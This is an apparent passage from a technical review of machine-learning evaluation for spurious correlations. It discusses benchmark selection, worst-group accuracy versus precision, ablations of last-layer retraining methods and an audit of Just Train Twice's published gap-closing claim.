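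The evidence about the number of groups is weaker. PDE's WGA is about two points below its average accuracy on Waterbirds and one point below on CelebA. The gap is roughly eight points on the two datasets with eight groups and ten on SpuCoSun. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the data change too. Part of the increase is also expected because WGA is the minimum over more groups. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, and if 16 groups of that size were equally accurate, the lowest measured accuracy would be about five points below their true accuracy by chance.

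Joshi and colleagues also report that group-balanced sampling beats group DRO on every dataset in this comparison, but group DRO is 0.8 points ahead on CelebA. Its results for SpuCoAnimals and the slow SpuCoSun are identical (69.9% WGA and 79.1% average accuracy), which may be a copying error.

The paper introducing SpuCoSun reports considerable room for improvement on it, but the paper's own check suggests otherwise. The pasted object hides the middle of the scene. With that area blanked out, so that no shortcut remained, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 71.3%. Group-balanced sampling came close to that, at 69.9%, on the slow version with the shortcut in place. ERM reached 82.8% when no object covered the scene, but no method can recover what the object hides. The experiments on the new datasets retrained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50, so the ceiling of about 71% applies to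 those fixed features. With a vision transformer, Spare's score on the slow version rose from 62.2% to 86.1%.

Poor hyperparameters lowered WGA more than the choice of method did. On average, the worst setting in the search reached at most 30% of the WGA of the best one, so a method capable of 70% could end up at 21% or less. The relative loss was greatest on UrbanCars and the two new datasets. On UrbanCars, trying 16 random settings per method raised WGA over the figures in the paper that introduced the dataset by 23 points on average and by as much as 37. That paper had concluded that fixing one shortcut tends to make the other worse, but much of the problem was evidently poor tuning.

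Tuning is especially expensive for methods that infer groups, because every setting requires a round of inference and then a full training run. Joshi and colleagues put the cost at about 100 times that of the other methods. They propose a shortcut:

1. Run only the inference step, with each candidate setting, on a validation set that has group labels.
2. Score how well it separates majority from minority examples.
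3. Train a final model only with the inferred groups from the best setting.

This score had a strong positive correlation with the final model's test WGA, though the correlation was somewhat weaker for Spare. On SpuCoAnimals, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set, plain accuracy is a poor score because the majority groups dominate it. The recommended score there is the lowest precision over groups. The procedure still requires validation group labels, and the final model's learning rate and penalty still have to be tuned in the usual way.

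Rankings can also change with the structure of the correlation. *Spawrious* is a set of generated images in two designs, each with three difficulty levels. In the first design, each class has its own background, and in the second, groups of classes share groups of backgrounds. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) reports that group DRO does very well on the easy version of the first design. On the hard version of the second design, only two variants of the paper's own method exceeded 60% WGA.

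### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Even on the right dataset, results can mislead if WGA is the only metric, because WGA doesn't measure precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.

Yang and colleagues found that the methods with higher worst-group accuracy (WGA) often had lower precision on their worst class. The table compares ERM with group DRO, using group labels and models selected by test WGA. In MIMICNotes, the task is to predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die in hospital.

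| Dataset | WGA, ERM | WGA, group DRO | Lowest precision, ERM | Lowest precision, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.6 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.0 | 76.4 | 61.5 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 70.6 | 57.8 | 49.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7 | 72.6 | 63.1 | 25.7 |

The CelebA figures are easier to judge as numbers of people. The test set has 2,660 blond people, 180 of them men. The published accuracies imply that group DRO correctly labels about 130 more of the blond people than ERM does, including 48 more men. It also wrongly labels about 870 more people as blond. On MIMICNotes, group DRO predicts death for roughly 29% of the patients, compared with about 4% for ERM, and three out of four of group DRO's predictions of death are wrong. A hospital might accept that many false alarms for a cheap extra check, but probably not for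 a decision about treatment.

(MIMICNotes also has an error somewhere in its published results. The main table gives ERM a WGA of 80.4% without group labels, although selection by test WGA, which should favour it, gives 18.7%. The lower figure fits the other measures, including a balanced accuracy of 59.9%.)

Waterbirds doesn't show this trade-off, which Yang and colleagues call fundamental, because both of its classes contain a minority group. A model that relies less on the background finds more of the waterbirds over land and makes fewer mistakes on landbirds over water, so precision rises along with WGA. In CelebA the hard group is in the rare class, and a model can improve its accuracy on that group just by predicting "blond" more readily. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks examples regardless of the cutoff, was 98.4% for ERM on CelebA and 98.1% for group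 DRO. Group DRO therefore ranked people no better overall, and a large part of its gain may come from a lower cutoff for "blond".

Precision also depends on how common the class is. If a model finds a share r of a class, wrongly includes a share f of everything else, and the class makes up a share π of the data, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For group DRO on CelebA, recall (r) is about 96%, the false positive rate (f) is about 9% and the share of positives (π) is 13%, which gives a precision of 61%. With equal classes, the same model would have a precision of 91%. Precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore be far higher than the precision a user will get.

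The extra figures a paper needs depend on what it claims. If it claims that a model relies less on the attribute, it should report the accuracy of every group, because the minority groups in all classes should improve, not just the one with the lowest accuracy. If it claims that the model is better to use, it needs to report average accuracy and the precision of each class, both at the class frequencies expected in use. If people will act on the model's probabilities, it also needs to report *calibration error*, the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy. On CelebA, calibration error rose from 3.3% with ERM to 8.0% with group DRO.

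### Choosing benchmarks for a claim

No standard collection of datasets suits every claim, so researchers have to decide what they are claiming before they choose datasets to test it. They also have to choose the datasets before seeing the results, because with a dozen available, almost any method will lead on some of them.

| Claim | Suitable datasets | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The method reduces reliance on a spurious correlation | Waterbirds, plus one with nearly equal classes, such as MetaShift | Minority groups improve in every class, and precision does not fall |
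| It handles rare classes | CheXpert, CelebA | It beats class balancing |
| It handles rare attributes | MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR | It beats group DRO if both use group labels |
| It works on unseen attributes | ImageNetBG, NICO++, Living17 | It beats ERM with the same pretrained network |
| It infers groups without labels | Both versions of SpuCoSun | The gain remains when the network learns the shortcut late |
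| It works beyond two classes and four groups | SpuCoAnimals, UrbanCars | It beats group-balanced sampling after equal tuning |

ImageNetBG appears in the table although it failed all of Bell and colleagues' tests. They evaluated it as a benchmark for spurious correlations, and its training data contain no minority groups. It can still test whether a classifier remains accurate on new backgrounds.

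For a claim about spurious correlations, a controlled series of datasets that varies the strength of the correlation is better evidence than a long list of unrelated datasets. The program that generates Waterbirds has a setting for this strength, which Bell and colleagues used to check K. Changing the setting keeps the class shares and the birds fixed, which a comparison between Waterbirds and CelebA cannot do. A method that reduces reliance on the background should gain little over a balanced baseline when there is no correlation, and more as the correlation gets stronger. If the gain is the same at every strength, it comes from something other than reduced reliance on the background.

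Recent papers cover only part of this. *SAGE* (2026) tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, all two-class image datasets. It lists JTT at 64.6% on MetaShift, while Yang and colleagues report over 82%, so the two papers evidently use different versions of the dataset. Wang and colleagues add text from CivilComments and a controlled test of the shortcut itself, a version of Colored MNIST where the task is to classify digits as odd or even and the link with colour reverses at test time. In all of these datasets, however, the make-up of each group stays the same between training and test. Jo and colleagues changed the species within Waterbirds' minority group between the two, and most of the methods they compared lost a good deal of WGA. A claim of robustness to new conditions also needs a test of this kind.

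Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because it records gender as one of two values assigned by an annotator and can reinforce views that harm people who fit neither. Dropping it makes comparison with older papers harder. CheXpert can replace it as a dataset with rare classes and a high K, but its worst-group scores may be even noisier. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the smallest group has 0.3% of the training images. If its share of the test set is the same, it has only about 100 test images, compared with 180 for blond men in CelebA.

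Someone with a particular application in mind is better off using their own data than any of these datasets, provided some of it has group labels. They can count the groups, train one ERM model and one reweighted model, and see which groups the models fail on and whether reweighting helps. If it doesn't, as Bell and colleagues found for Dollar Street, the problem is probably something other than a spurious correlation, and a method's rank on Waterbirds is a poor guide to how well it will work there.

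## Finding out which ingredient of a method produces its gain

A new method usually differs from its baseline in several ways. Besides the idea it is named for, it may use more data, better-balanced data, more group labels, a stronger pretrained network or different image augmentation. Any of these can raise worst-group accuracy, so a researcher who wants to credit the idea with the gain has to change them one at a time. Last-layer retraining is the best worked example, because several teams have tested its ingredients separately and the accepted explanation for its gain has changed.

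### How deep feature reweighting works

A classification network has two parts. The *feature extractor* turns an image or text into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer combines them into a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed DFR, which keeps the extractor and replaces the last layer:

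1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the features of a separate, held-out set of examples.
3. Keep all the held-out examples from the smallest group and an equal number, drawn at random, from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these features, with an ℓ1 penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the resulting weights.

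The held-out set is normally the validation set, so on Waterbirds each fit uses four groups of 133 images. The penalty strength is the only setting to tune.

Refitting the last layer relies on the network having learned the right features but given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey at test time. An ERM network that scored 73.8% on the worst group with ordinary backgrounds scored 93.7% on grey. Another, trained without any minority images, went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognize the birds, but the background often outweighed the birds in their predictions. Refitting can fail, though, when the shortcut perfectly predicts the class in training and the real feature is much harder to learn. In one artificial dataset, a handwritten 0 or 1 always matched the class, and without it the network had to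 tell cars from trucks. Refitting did not recover that distinction well.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 | 60.8 |
| JTT | Selection on validation data | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
| SSA | Fitting and selection on validation data | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 | 81.3 |
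| DFR | Fitting and selection on validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 82.0 |

SSA (spread spurious attribute) uses the validation group labels to guess those of the training set. DFR leads JTT by four points on average but leads SSA, which has the same labels, by only 0.2. Much of DFR's lead over JTT may therefore come from its extra use of labels. DFR is still much simpler than SSA, which is a good reason to use it.

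### Splitting the gain into steps

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported enough variants to split DFR's gain into steps. They used half of the validation set as their held-out set and fixed the hyperparameters for all the runs below.

| Training procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
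| ERM on the training set | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| ERM on the training and held-out sets | 81.6 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 69.1 |
| Last layer refitted on the held-out set, no balancing | 87.5 | 45.4 | 54.7 | 64.5 |
| Last layer refitted with balanced classes | 92.3 | 71.1 | 78.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer refitted with balanced groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

(The networks in the last row had trained with balanced classes from the start. This matters little, since it changes the row above by less than three points.)

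The same method's gains come from different ingredients on different datasets. On Waterbirds, nearly half of the 20-point gain comes from adding about 600 images to ordinary training. Those images come from the balanced validation set, so they make the training data more balanced as well as larger. Group balancing gains only 0.1 points over class balancing. On CelebA, extra data adds almost nothing, class balancing adds 26 points, and group labels add another 16. On CivilComments, nearly all of the gain comes from class balancing. On MultiNLI, only group balancing helps, and it beats ERM with the same data by just 1.7 points.

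A second experiment varied the group balance while keeping the classes balanced and the size of the held-out set fixed. On CelebA, for example, full group balance means 92 people from each group. At 25% balance, the held-out set has 23 blond men and 161 blond women.

| Share of the worst group kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
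| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 100% | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

Group balance matters a great deal on the two image datasets but hardly at all on the two text datasets, where the differences are well within the variation between runs.

### Balancing without group labels

Class-balanced last-layer retraining needs no group labels. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) goes a step further and tries to find the minority examples. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM on 80% of the training set and refit its last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out example i gets a weight proportional to

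exp(−γ × p(i)) / n(y)

where p(i) is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, n(y) is the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ is a setting to tune. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.10 counts 42 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.95. A penalty also keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

On Waterbirds, this value of γ gives 31% of the total weight to waterbirds over land, although they make up only 1.2% of the images, or about 11 images in the held-out fifth. AFR scored 90.4% on the worst group, compared with 92.9% for DFR.

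Setting γ = 0 reduces AFR's formula to class balancing, which makes it easy to test what the search for minority examples adds. Qiu and colleagues found that γ = 0 already raised WGA considerably on Waterbirds, where the worst group belongs to the rarer class. Some of AFR's gain over ERM therefore comes from class balancing.

AFR did less well on CelebA, at 82.0%. No value of γ came close to balancing the groups, because another group with low accuracy was 14 times as large as the blond men and received most of the weight. With true group labels, the same retraining reached 86%. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small network to produce the most balanced weights possible from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but these didn't balance the groups either. That suggests a limit for any method that relies on this information, including JTT.

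### The "free lunch"

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that last-layer retraining sometimes improved worst-group accuracy substantially even when the held-out examples came from the same skewed training set. If the method worked mainly by adding balanced data, it should have had no effect there. They compared a network trained on the whole training set with one trained on 95% of it, whose last layer they then refitted on the remaining 5%. They balanced the classes at every stage. They called this a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data or labels.

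| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM on all the data | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| Class-balanced ERM on 95%, last layer on 5% | 72.4 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 64.4 |
| Difference | −0.2 | +7.8 | +20.5 | −3.0 |

The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 17 points. In its detailed results, the largest gain is 20.5 points in one table and 17.7 in another, both on CivilComments. The average gain over the four datasets is about six points, and there is no gain on Waterbirds unless the balanced validation images are added.

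The baseline on CivilComments is also suspiciously weak. Class-balanced sampling did worse there than plain ERM, which scored 63.8%, probably because of the late collapse that LaBonte and colleagues described in 2024. The 2023 paper quotes results for class-balanced sampling with early stopping, which scored 78.9% on CivilComments and 76.8% on CelebA. The "free lunch" last-layer procedure beats that baseline by 1.8 points on CivilComments but falls 2.7 points short of it on CelebA. However, the early stopping used validation group labels, which the last-layer procedure did not use.

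### Testing two explanations

Hill and colleagues set out to explain the free lunch and began with a hypothesis about *neural collapse*. This is a tendency, late in training, for the features of all training examples in a class to converge on the class average. Their hypothesis had three steps:

1. The majority group dominates each class average, so collapse gives ERM a biased last layer.
2. Held-out examples do not collapse, because the network has not trained on them, so minority and majority examples remain distinguishable.
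3. Gradient descent on these features approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which under some conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy.

To test for collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes with the spread between class averages:

NC₁ = (1/K) × trace(W B†)

Here K is the number of classes, W is the covariance of the features around their class averages, B is the covariance of the class averages, and B† is the pseudo-inverse of B, used because B has no inverse. NC₁ approaches zero as the features collapse. For ResNet-50, W and B each have about 100,000 rows and columns and together would fill 150 gigabytes of memory. Hill and colleagues avoided storing them by drawing random vectors z and averaging zᵀWB†z, whose expected value is the trace of WB†, which takes about two megabytes.

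NC₁ fell during the first few epochs and then levelled off well above zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other, a loose standard that leaves room for some difference between the two sets of features. The third step also failed, as the retrained layer had still not reached the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin did not predict its test accuracy well either, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds, about 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

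They then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in each set separately, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage fixed. The ERM baseline also trained on the held-out examples, so neither method had more data.

Retraining clearly improved results only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it made them worse when the held-out set was less balanced. Refitting the last layer at a given ratio gave about the same WGA as training the whole network at that ratio. The results were similar for Swin-Tiny, a transformer about the size of ResNet-50, on the two image datasets.

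Hill and colleagues also report the correlation between the WGA of retrained models and that of ERM. It averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. Each coefficient appears to be based on only five training ratios, and one for CelebA is 0.35. These correlations are weaker evidence than the direct comparison, because the correlation with ERM would still be perfect if retraining added ten points at every ratio.

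The conclusion also held with the datasets' natural group sizes. On all four datasets, retraining without class balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's.

### What remains of the earlier claim

Hill and colleagues conclude that last-layer methods succeed mainly through implicit group balancing. This fits AFR, whose weights favour the minority groups, and the earlier Waterbirds results, which used the balanced validation set. It fits the largest "free lunch" gain, on CivilComments, less well, because both stages used the same class balancing and equally skewed groups. The difference was that sampling damaged the full network but not the refitted last layer, which Hill and colleagues themselves attribute to how the full network trains.

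Whether the data are new to the network also matters. When LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar refitted the last layer on class-balanced examples the network had already seen, WGA on CivilComments rose only from 60.2% to 61.9%. With held-out examples, it reached 77.9%. The likely reason is that a network makes few errors on data it has already trained on, which also hampered DFR in Delzer and Bender's study.

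Their more elaborate method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), is also hard to explain by balance alone. SELF picks up to 500 held-out examples that look informative and continues training the last layer on them. One version picks examples that the network misclassifies, and another picks those on which the final network and an early-stopped copy disagree most. A third picks at random, as a control.

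| Choice of examples | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out examples, new last layer | 73.7 | 80.4 |
| Random | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Misclassified | 83.0 | 62.7 |
| Disagreement | 83.9 | 79.1 |

On CivilComments, the version that selected misclassified examples did worst by far, even though 51% of those examples came from the worst group, compared with about 7% of the whole held-out set. The last layer could fit fewer than 1% of the selected examples, so the larger share from the worst group was no help. The examples may have been mislabelled or too hard for the existing features.

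On CelebA, selecting examples by disagreement gains 10.2 points over ordinary class-balanced retraining, but selecting them at random gains 6.5. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on selecting by disagreement. It may come from continuing to train the old last layer instead of starting a new one, or from tuning, because SELF used validation group labels to choose its settings and ordinary retraining did not. The remaining 3.7 points are less than the random version's standard deviation of 6.4.

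The remaining advantage of last-layer retraining is mostly practical. It lets a researcher balance a small held-out set instead of the whole training set, and refitting takes minutes. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, class-balanced retraining also brought networks trained with an unsuitable form of class balancing up to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM. In three cases it did better than every ERM variant by at least one standard deviation, but with 64 combinations of dataset and balancing technique, a few such results could be due to chance.

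### Does the gain come from the features or the last layer?

Even a method that trains the whole network may improve only its last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested for this directly in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to both the new model and the baseline, so that only their features differed. On Waterbirds, DFR raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO went from 90.6% to about 90%. Group DRO's 22-point lead disappeared, so its features were no better than ERM's for this task. Across the paper's six datasets, no robust training method kept more than a one- or two-point advantage. DFR also did not improve the best group DRO models on the standard datasets, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

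In the same test of strong regularization on CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest ERM score, about five points below the best setting, but the highest score after DFR. Weight decay had evidently improved how the last layer used the features rather than the features themselves.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They balanced the extractor and the last layer separately, and the gains of 8 points under spurious correlation and 12 points under class imbalance came entirely from balancing the last layer.

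Under attribute imbalance, only balancing the feature extractor's training helped, and Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that ERM features are not always good enough. The gain was 1.1 points, which is weak evidence, especially as they balanced by class and not by group. Refitting the last layer with group labels did help on MultiNLI, which has attribute imbalance. This improved on ERM by 8.8 points in the original DFR experiments and by 3.4 in the 2023 ones.

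*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) gives better evidence that the last layer's features can be insufficient. Because a network can discard useful information before its last layer, Hameed et al. fit the classifier to selected features from all layers, and they report significant gains in WGA on several standard benchmarks. Crediting such a gain to the earlier layers requires a comparison with a classifier fitted to features selected in the same way from the last layer alone.

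### The pretrained network as a confounder

Nearly all of these experiments start from a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images or text. Izmailov and colleagues measured how much this pretraining contributes by refitting the last layer of pretrained networks that had never trained on the dataset being studied.

| Pretrained network | Dataset | WGA without training the extractor | WGA after training it |
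|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| ConvNeXt Large | Waterbirds | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| BERT-Base | MultiNLI | 37.4 | 73.8 |
| DeBERTa-Large | MultiNLI | 61.8 | 84.8 |

The extractor hardly needs training on Waterbirds, because ConvNeXt Large was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, whose classes include many of the same bird species. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns better features. MultiNLI is more suitable, because the features improve a great deal during training. CelebA lies in between. The best extractor not trained on CelebA reached 88.3%, and the best trained one reached 92.2%.

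A stronger network can also outdo a robust training method. With plain ERM, ConvNeXt Large scored 88.9% on Waterbirds, 20 points more than ResNet-50. On MultiNLI, DeBERTa-Large scored 81.2% with plain ERM, while group DRO with BERT scored 77.7% in its original paper.

A larger network alone can still have low WGA, though. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on CelebA with ERM, and the best reached only 51%. The strongest networks had much better features, but needed a balanced last layer to benefit from them. LaBonte and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that larger models improve WGA reliably only with a suitable form of class balancing.

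One variant of ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after DFR. A model that recognized every bird correctly should score only about 93% on the original labels, because some of them are wrong. The variant had probably learned some of the labelling errors, so a further gain at this level may not reflect better bird recognition.

Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, can have a similar effect. Mixing pairs of images together lowered WGA after DFR from 42% to 30% on a set of satellite images, but helped on Waterbirds and CelebA. A baseline should therefore be run with the new method's network and augmentation, and again without the augmentation in case it does harm.

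### An ablation plan

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a method and measures the effect. It starts with a list of everything that differs between the new method and its best baseline, including what the paper treats as implementation details. A separate run then tests each difference.

| Possible source of the gain | Run that isolates it |
|---|---|
| More data | ERM on every example that the new method fits, including validation examples |
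| Better-balanced held-out data | The new method with a held-out set drawn from the training set |
| Class balance | The baseline with the same class shares, produced by the same technique |
| Group labels | A simple method that uses the same labels, such as DFR or SUBG |
| A rule for choosing examples | The same number of examples chosen at random |
| Pretrained network or augmentation | Both methods with the old version and both with the new one |
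| Better features | DFR applied to both finished models |
| The idea the method is named for | The full method with only that part removed |

The last run is the most important, and its replacement should change only the ingredient being tested. For example, to test AFR's search for minority examples, a researcher should set γ to zero and keep the held-out split, class weights and penalty. Going back to plain ERM would remove those three as well.

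The measured gain from one part of a method can depend on whether it is added to the baseline or removed from the full method, because another part may do the same job. In the 2023 CelebA experiments, class balancing while training the whole network raised WGA by 22 points, from 44.1% to 66.3%. When the last layer was later refitted with balanced classes, the same step added only 2.6 points, from 71.1% to 73.7%. Running both tests reveals this overlap, whereas testing the step only on plain ERM would make it look essential to the full method, and only removing it from the full method would make it look nearly useless.

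Every variant needs its own tuning, because the full method's settings were chosen with all the parts in place. If the budget doesn't cover every variant, the two most useful runs are the method without the idea it is named after and the baseline with the same data and labels. A single part often adds only two or three points, so both runs need several seeds and a paired comparison.

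## Reporting a fair comparison, with one published claim audited

Readers can check a comparison only if the paper reports how each score was obtained. The best-known claim for Just Train Twice (JTT) is that it closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy (WGA) between ERM and group DRO without using group labels in training. This claim is a good test case because Liu and colleagues published enough detail for others to repeat the calculation, and two other teams have since rerun the method.

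### Recomputing the 75%

The share of the gap that a method closes is

(WGA of the method − WGA of ERM) / (WGA of group DRO − WGA of ERM)

The 2021 scores give these shares:

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Share closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 95% |
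| Average score | 61.3 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 78% |

The mean of the four shares is 75%, so the published arithmetic is right. Averaging the scores first gives 78%.

Idrissi and colleagues reran all three methods and, like Liu and colleagues, selected models by validation WGA. The next table repeats the calculation with the scores from these reruns and adds class reweighting (RWY).

| Dataset | Gap between ERM and group DRO | JTT's gain over ERM | Share closed | Class reweighting's gain | Share closed |
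|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.6 | +0.1 | 6% | +0.6 | 38% |
| CelebA | 7.2 | −4.1 | −57% | +3.2 | 44% |
| MultiNLI | 10.4 | −0.1 | −1% | +0.4 | 4% |
| CivilComments | 8.6 | +6.5 | 76% | +6.2 | 72% |
| Average score | 7.0 | +0.6 | 9% | +2.7 | 39% |

The share of the gap that JTT closes falls from 78% to 9% when computed from the average scores, and from 75% to 6% when computed as the average of the four shares. Some of the individual shares mean little. On Waterbirds, for example, the whole gap is 1.6 points, while group DRO's standard deviation over five runs is 3.4. The average is more informative. JTT's average gain is 0.6 points, with a 95% margin of about 2.4 points from seed-to-seed variation, so the true gain could plausibly be as high as 3 points, but closing 75% of the gap would take more than 5.

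### How much of the change comes from ERM

Between the two studies, ERM's average score rose by about 12 points, JTT's fell by 3.3 and group DRO's fell by 1.5. JTT's lead over ERM shrank from 16.2 points to 0.6, and about four fifths of that drop comes from the higher ERM score. Replacing the 2021 averages one at a time shows the effect on the share:

| 2021 scores replaced by the rerun's | Share closed by JTT |
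|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| ERM only | 46% |
| JTT only | 62% |
| ERM and JTT | 7% |
| All three | 9% |

The better ERM score alone removes just over half of JTT's lead, and JTT's own lower score accounts for the rest.

The reason JTT's advantage over ERM shrank also differs between datasets. On CelebA and Waterbirds, it shrank mainly because ERM gained 32.5 and 12.9 points, while JTT lost only 5.5 and 1.1. On MultiNLI, ERM scored almost the same in both studies (67.9% and 67.6%), and JTT's advantage disappeared because JTT dropped from 72.6% to 67.5%.

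The hyperparameter search helps explain ERM's weak scores in 2021. On each image dataset, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and ℓ2 penalty for ERM. For JTT, they could combine the same three pairs with different values of its two extra settings. On the text datasets, they tried two optimizers for ERM and up to 24 combinations of settings for JTT. The best ERM setting that Idrissi and colleagues found for CelebA, a learning rate of 0.0001 with a penalty of 0.1, was not among the three pairs that Liu and colleagues tried.

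Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a rule for such cases. If the method with the smaller search budget wins, more searching for it would not change the result. But nobody can tell whether a win by the method with the larger budget, which was JTT in 2021, is due to the method or the budget.

### JTT and class reweighting

In the rerun, class reweighting averages 2.1 points higher than JTT, although it has two fewer settings to tune. About 1.8 of those points come from CelebA, where JTT's standard deviation is 7.7. On the other three datasets, the two methods are within half a point of each other. The 95% margin on the average difference is about 2.3 points, so the rerun supports the claim that class reweighting does as well as JTT, but not that it does better.

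CivilComments is the only dataset where JTT keeps most of its original gain, and there JTT appears to be a form of class reweighting. Liu and colleagues report that JTT's error set included 97% of the toxic comments mentioning Christians. That group was 8.6 times as common in the error set as in the training data, which implies that the error set held about 11% of all comments. Toxic comments also make up 11% of the data. Every other toxic group was about 8.5 times as common in the error set, and every non-toxic group was less than a tenth as common. The first model had evidently labelled almost everything non-toxic, so the error set was roughly the same as the set of toxic comments.

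JTT then included each of those misclassified examples six times per epoch, which raised the toxic share of the training examples from 11% to a little over 40%. Liu and colleagues acknowledged part of this in 2021, when they noted that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments.

### A second rerun, and results without group labels

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives a third estimate. With every model selected by test WGA, the averages over the same four datasets are 65.6% for ERM, 68.9% for JTT and 78.6% for group DRO, so JTT closes 25% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. JTT scored 8.6 points lower than in its original paper, while ERM scored only about four points higher than in 2021, so a strong baseline can't be the main reason for the low share.

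The search space may explain that, because JTT depends on stopping its first model early and regularizing strongly, and the search allowed little of either. Yang and colleagues let JTT's first stage take between 20% and 80% of the training steps, whereas Liu and colleagues chose a single epoch out of up to 50 for CelebA. The benchmark's search also left out the ℓ2 penalty, which Liu and colleagues had set to 0.1 on CelebA and 1 on Waterbirds.

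When the validation data also lacks group labels, JTT averages 60.1% over all 12 datasets in the benchmark, ERM 59.9%, and resampling by class 64.3%. Although JTT and ERM nearly tie on average, JTT is 18.7 points ahead on the CheXpert chest X-rays and 12.2 points behind on CivilComments. On the four standard datasets, JTT averages 58.9%, about five points less than ERM.

This result does not contradict the 2021 claim, which assumed that the validation set had group labels. Liu and colleagues warned that JTT needs these labels. When they tuned JTT by average accuracy instead, its WGA fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the scores of their ERM models tuned by WGA.

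Later papers report similar results. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that JTT performed mostly on par with other methods when models were selected using validation subgroup labels. When they were selected by overall accuracy, JTT improved on ERM only on the simple MNIST digits. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024), plain ERM scored 34.5% on CelebA. Rescaling the trained model's class scores, without retraining, raised that to 88.5%, level with group DRO at 88.4%. Much of the gap that JTT was meant to close on CelebA can therefore come from the model's decision threshold.

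The 2021 scores remain in circulation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, from 2026, still lists them for JTT on all four datasets.

### What the audit leaves open

The reruns changed many things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them raised the ERM score. Idrissi and colleagues allowed more epochs on every dataset (360 instead of 300 on Waterbirds, for example) and searched over batch size, which Liu and colleagues had fixed.

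It also doesn't show how well JTT could do with better tuning. On CelebA, the rerun had 105 possible combinations of values for ERM and 1,890 for JTT, but it made 50 random draws for each method. The combination that Liu and colleagues had published for CelebA was one of the 1,890. If all combinations were equally likely, the search had less than a 3% chance of trying it.

On the text datasets, Liu and colleagues found it helpful to train JTT's first model with plain gradient descent (SGD) and the second with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer. Idrissi and colleagues describe using AdamW for their text models. This difference could explain JTT's five-point drop on MultiNLI, though nobody has tested this.

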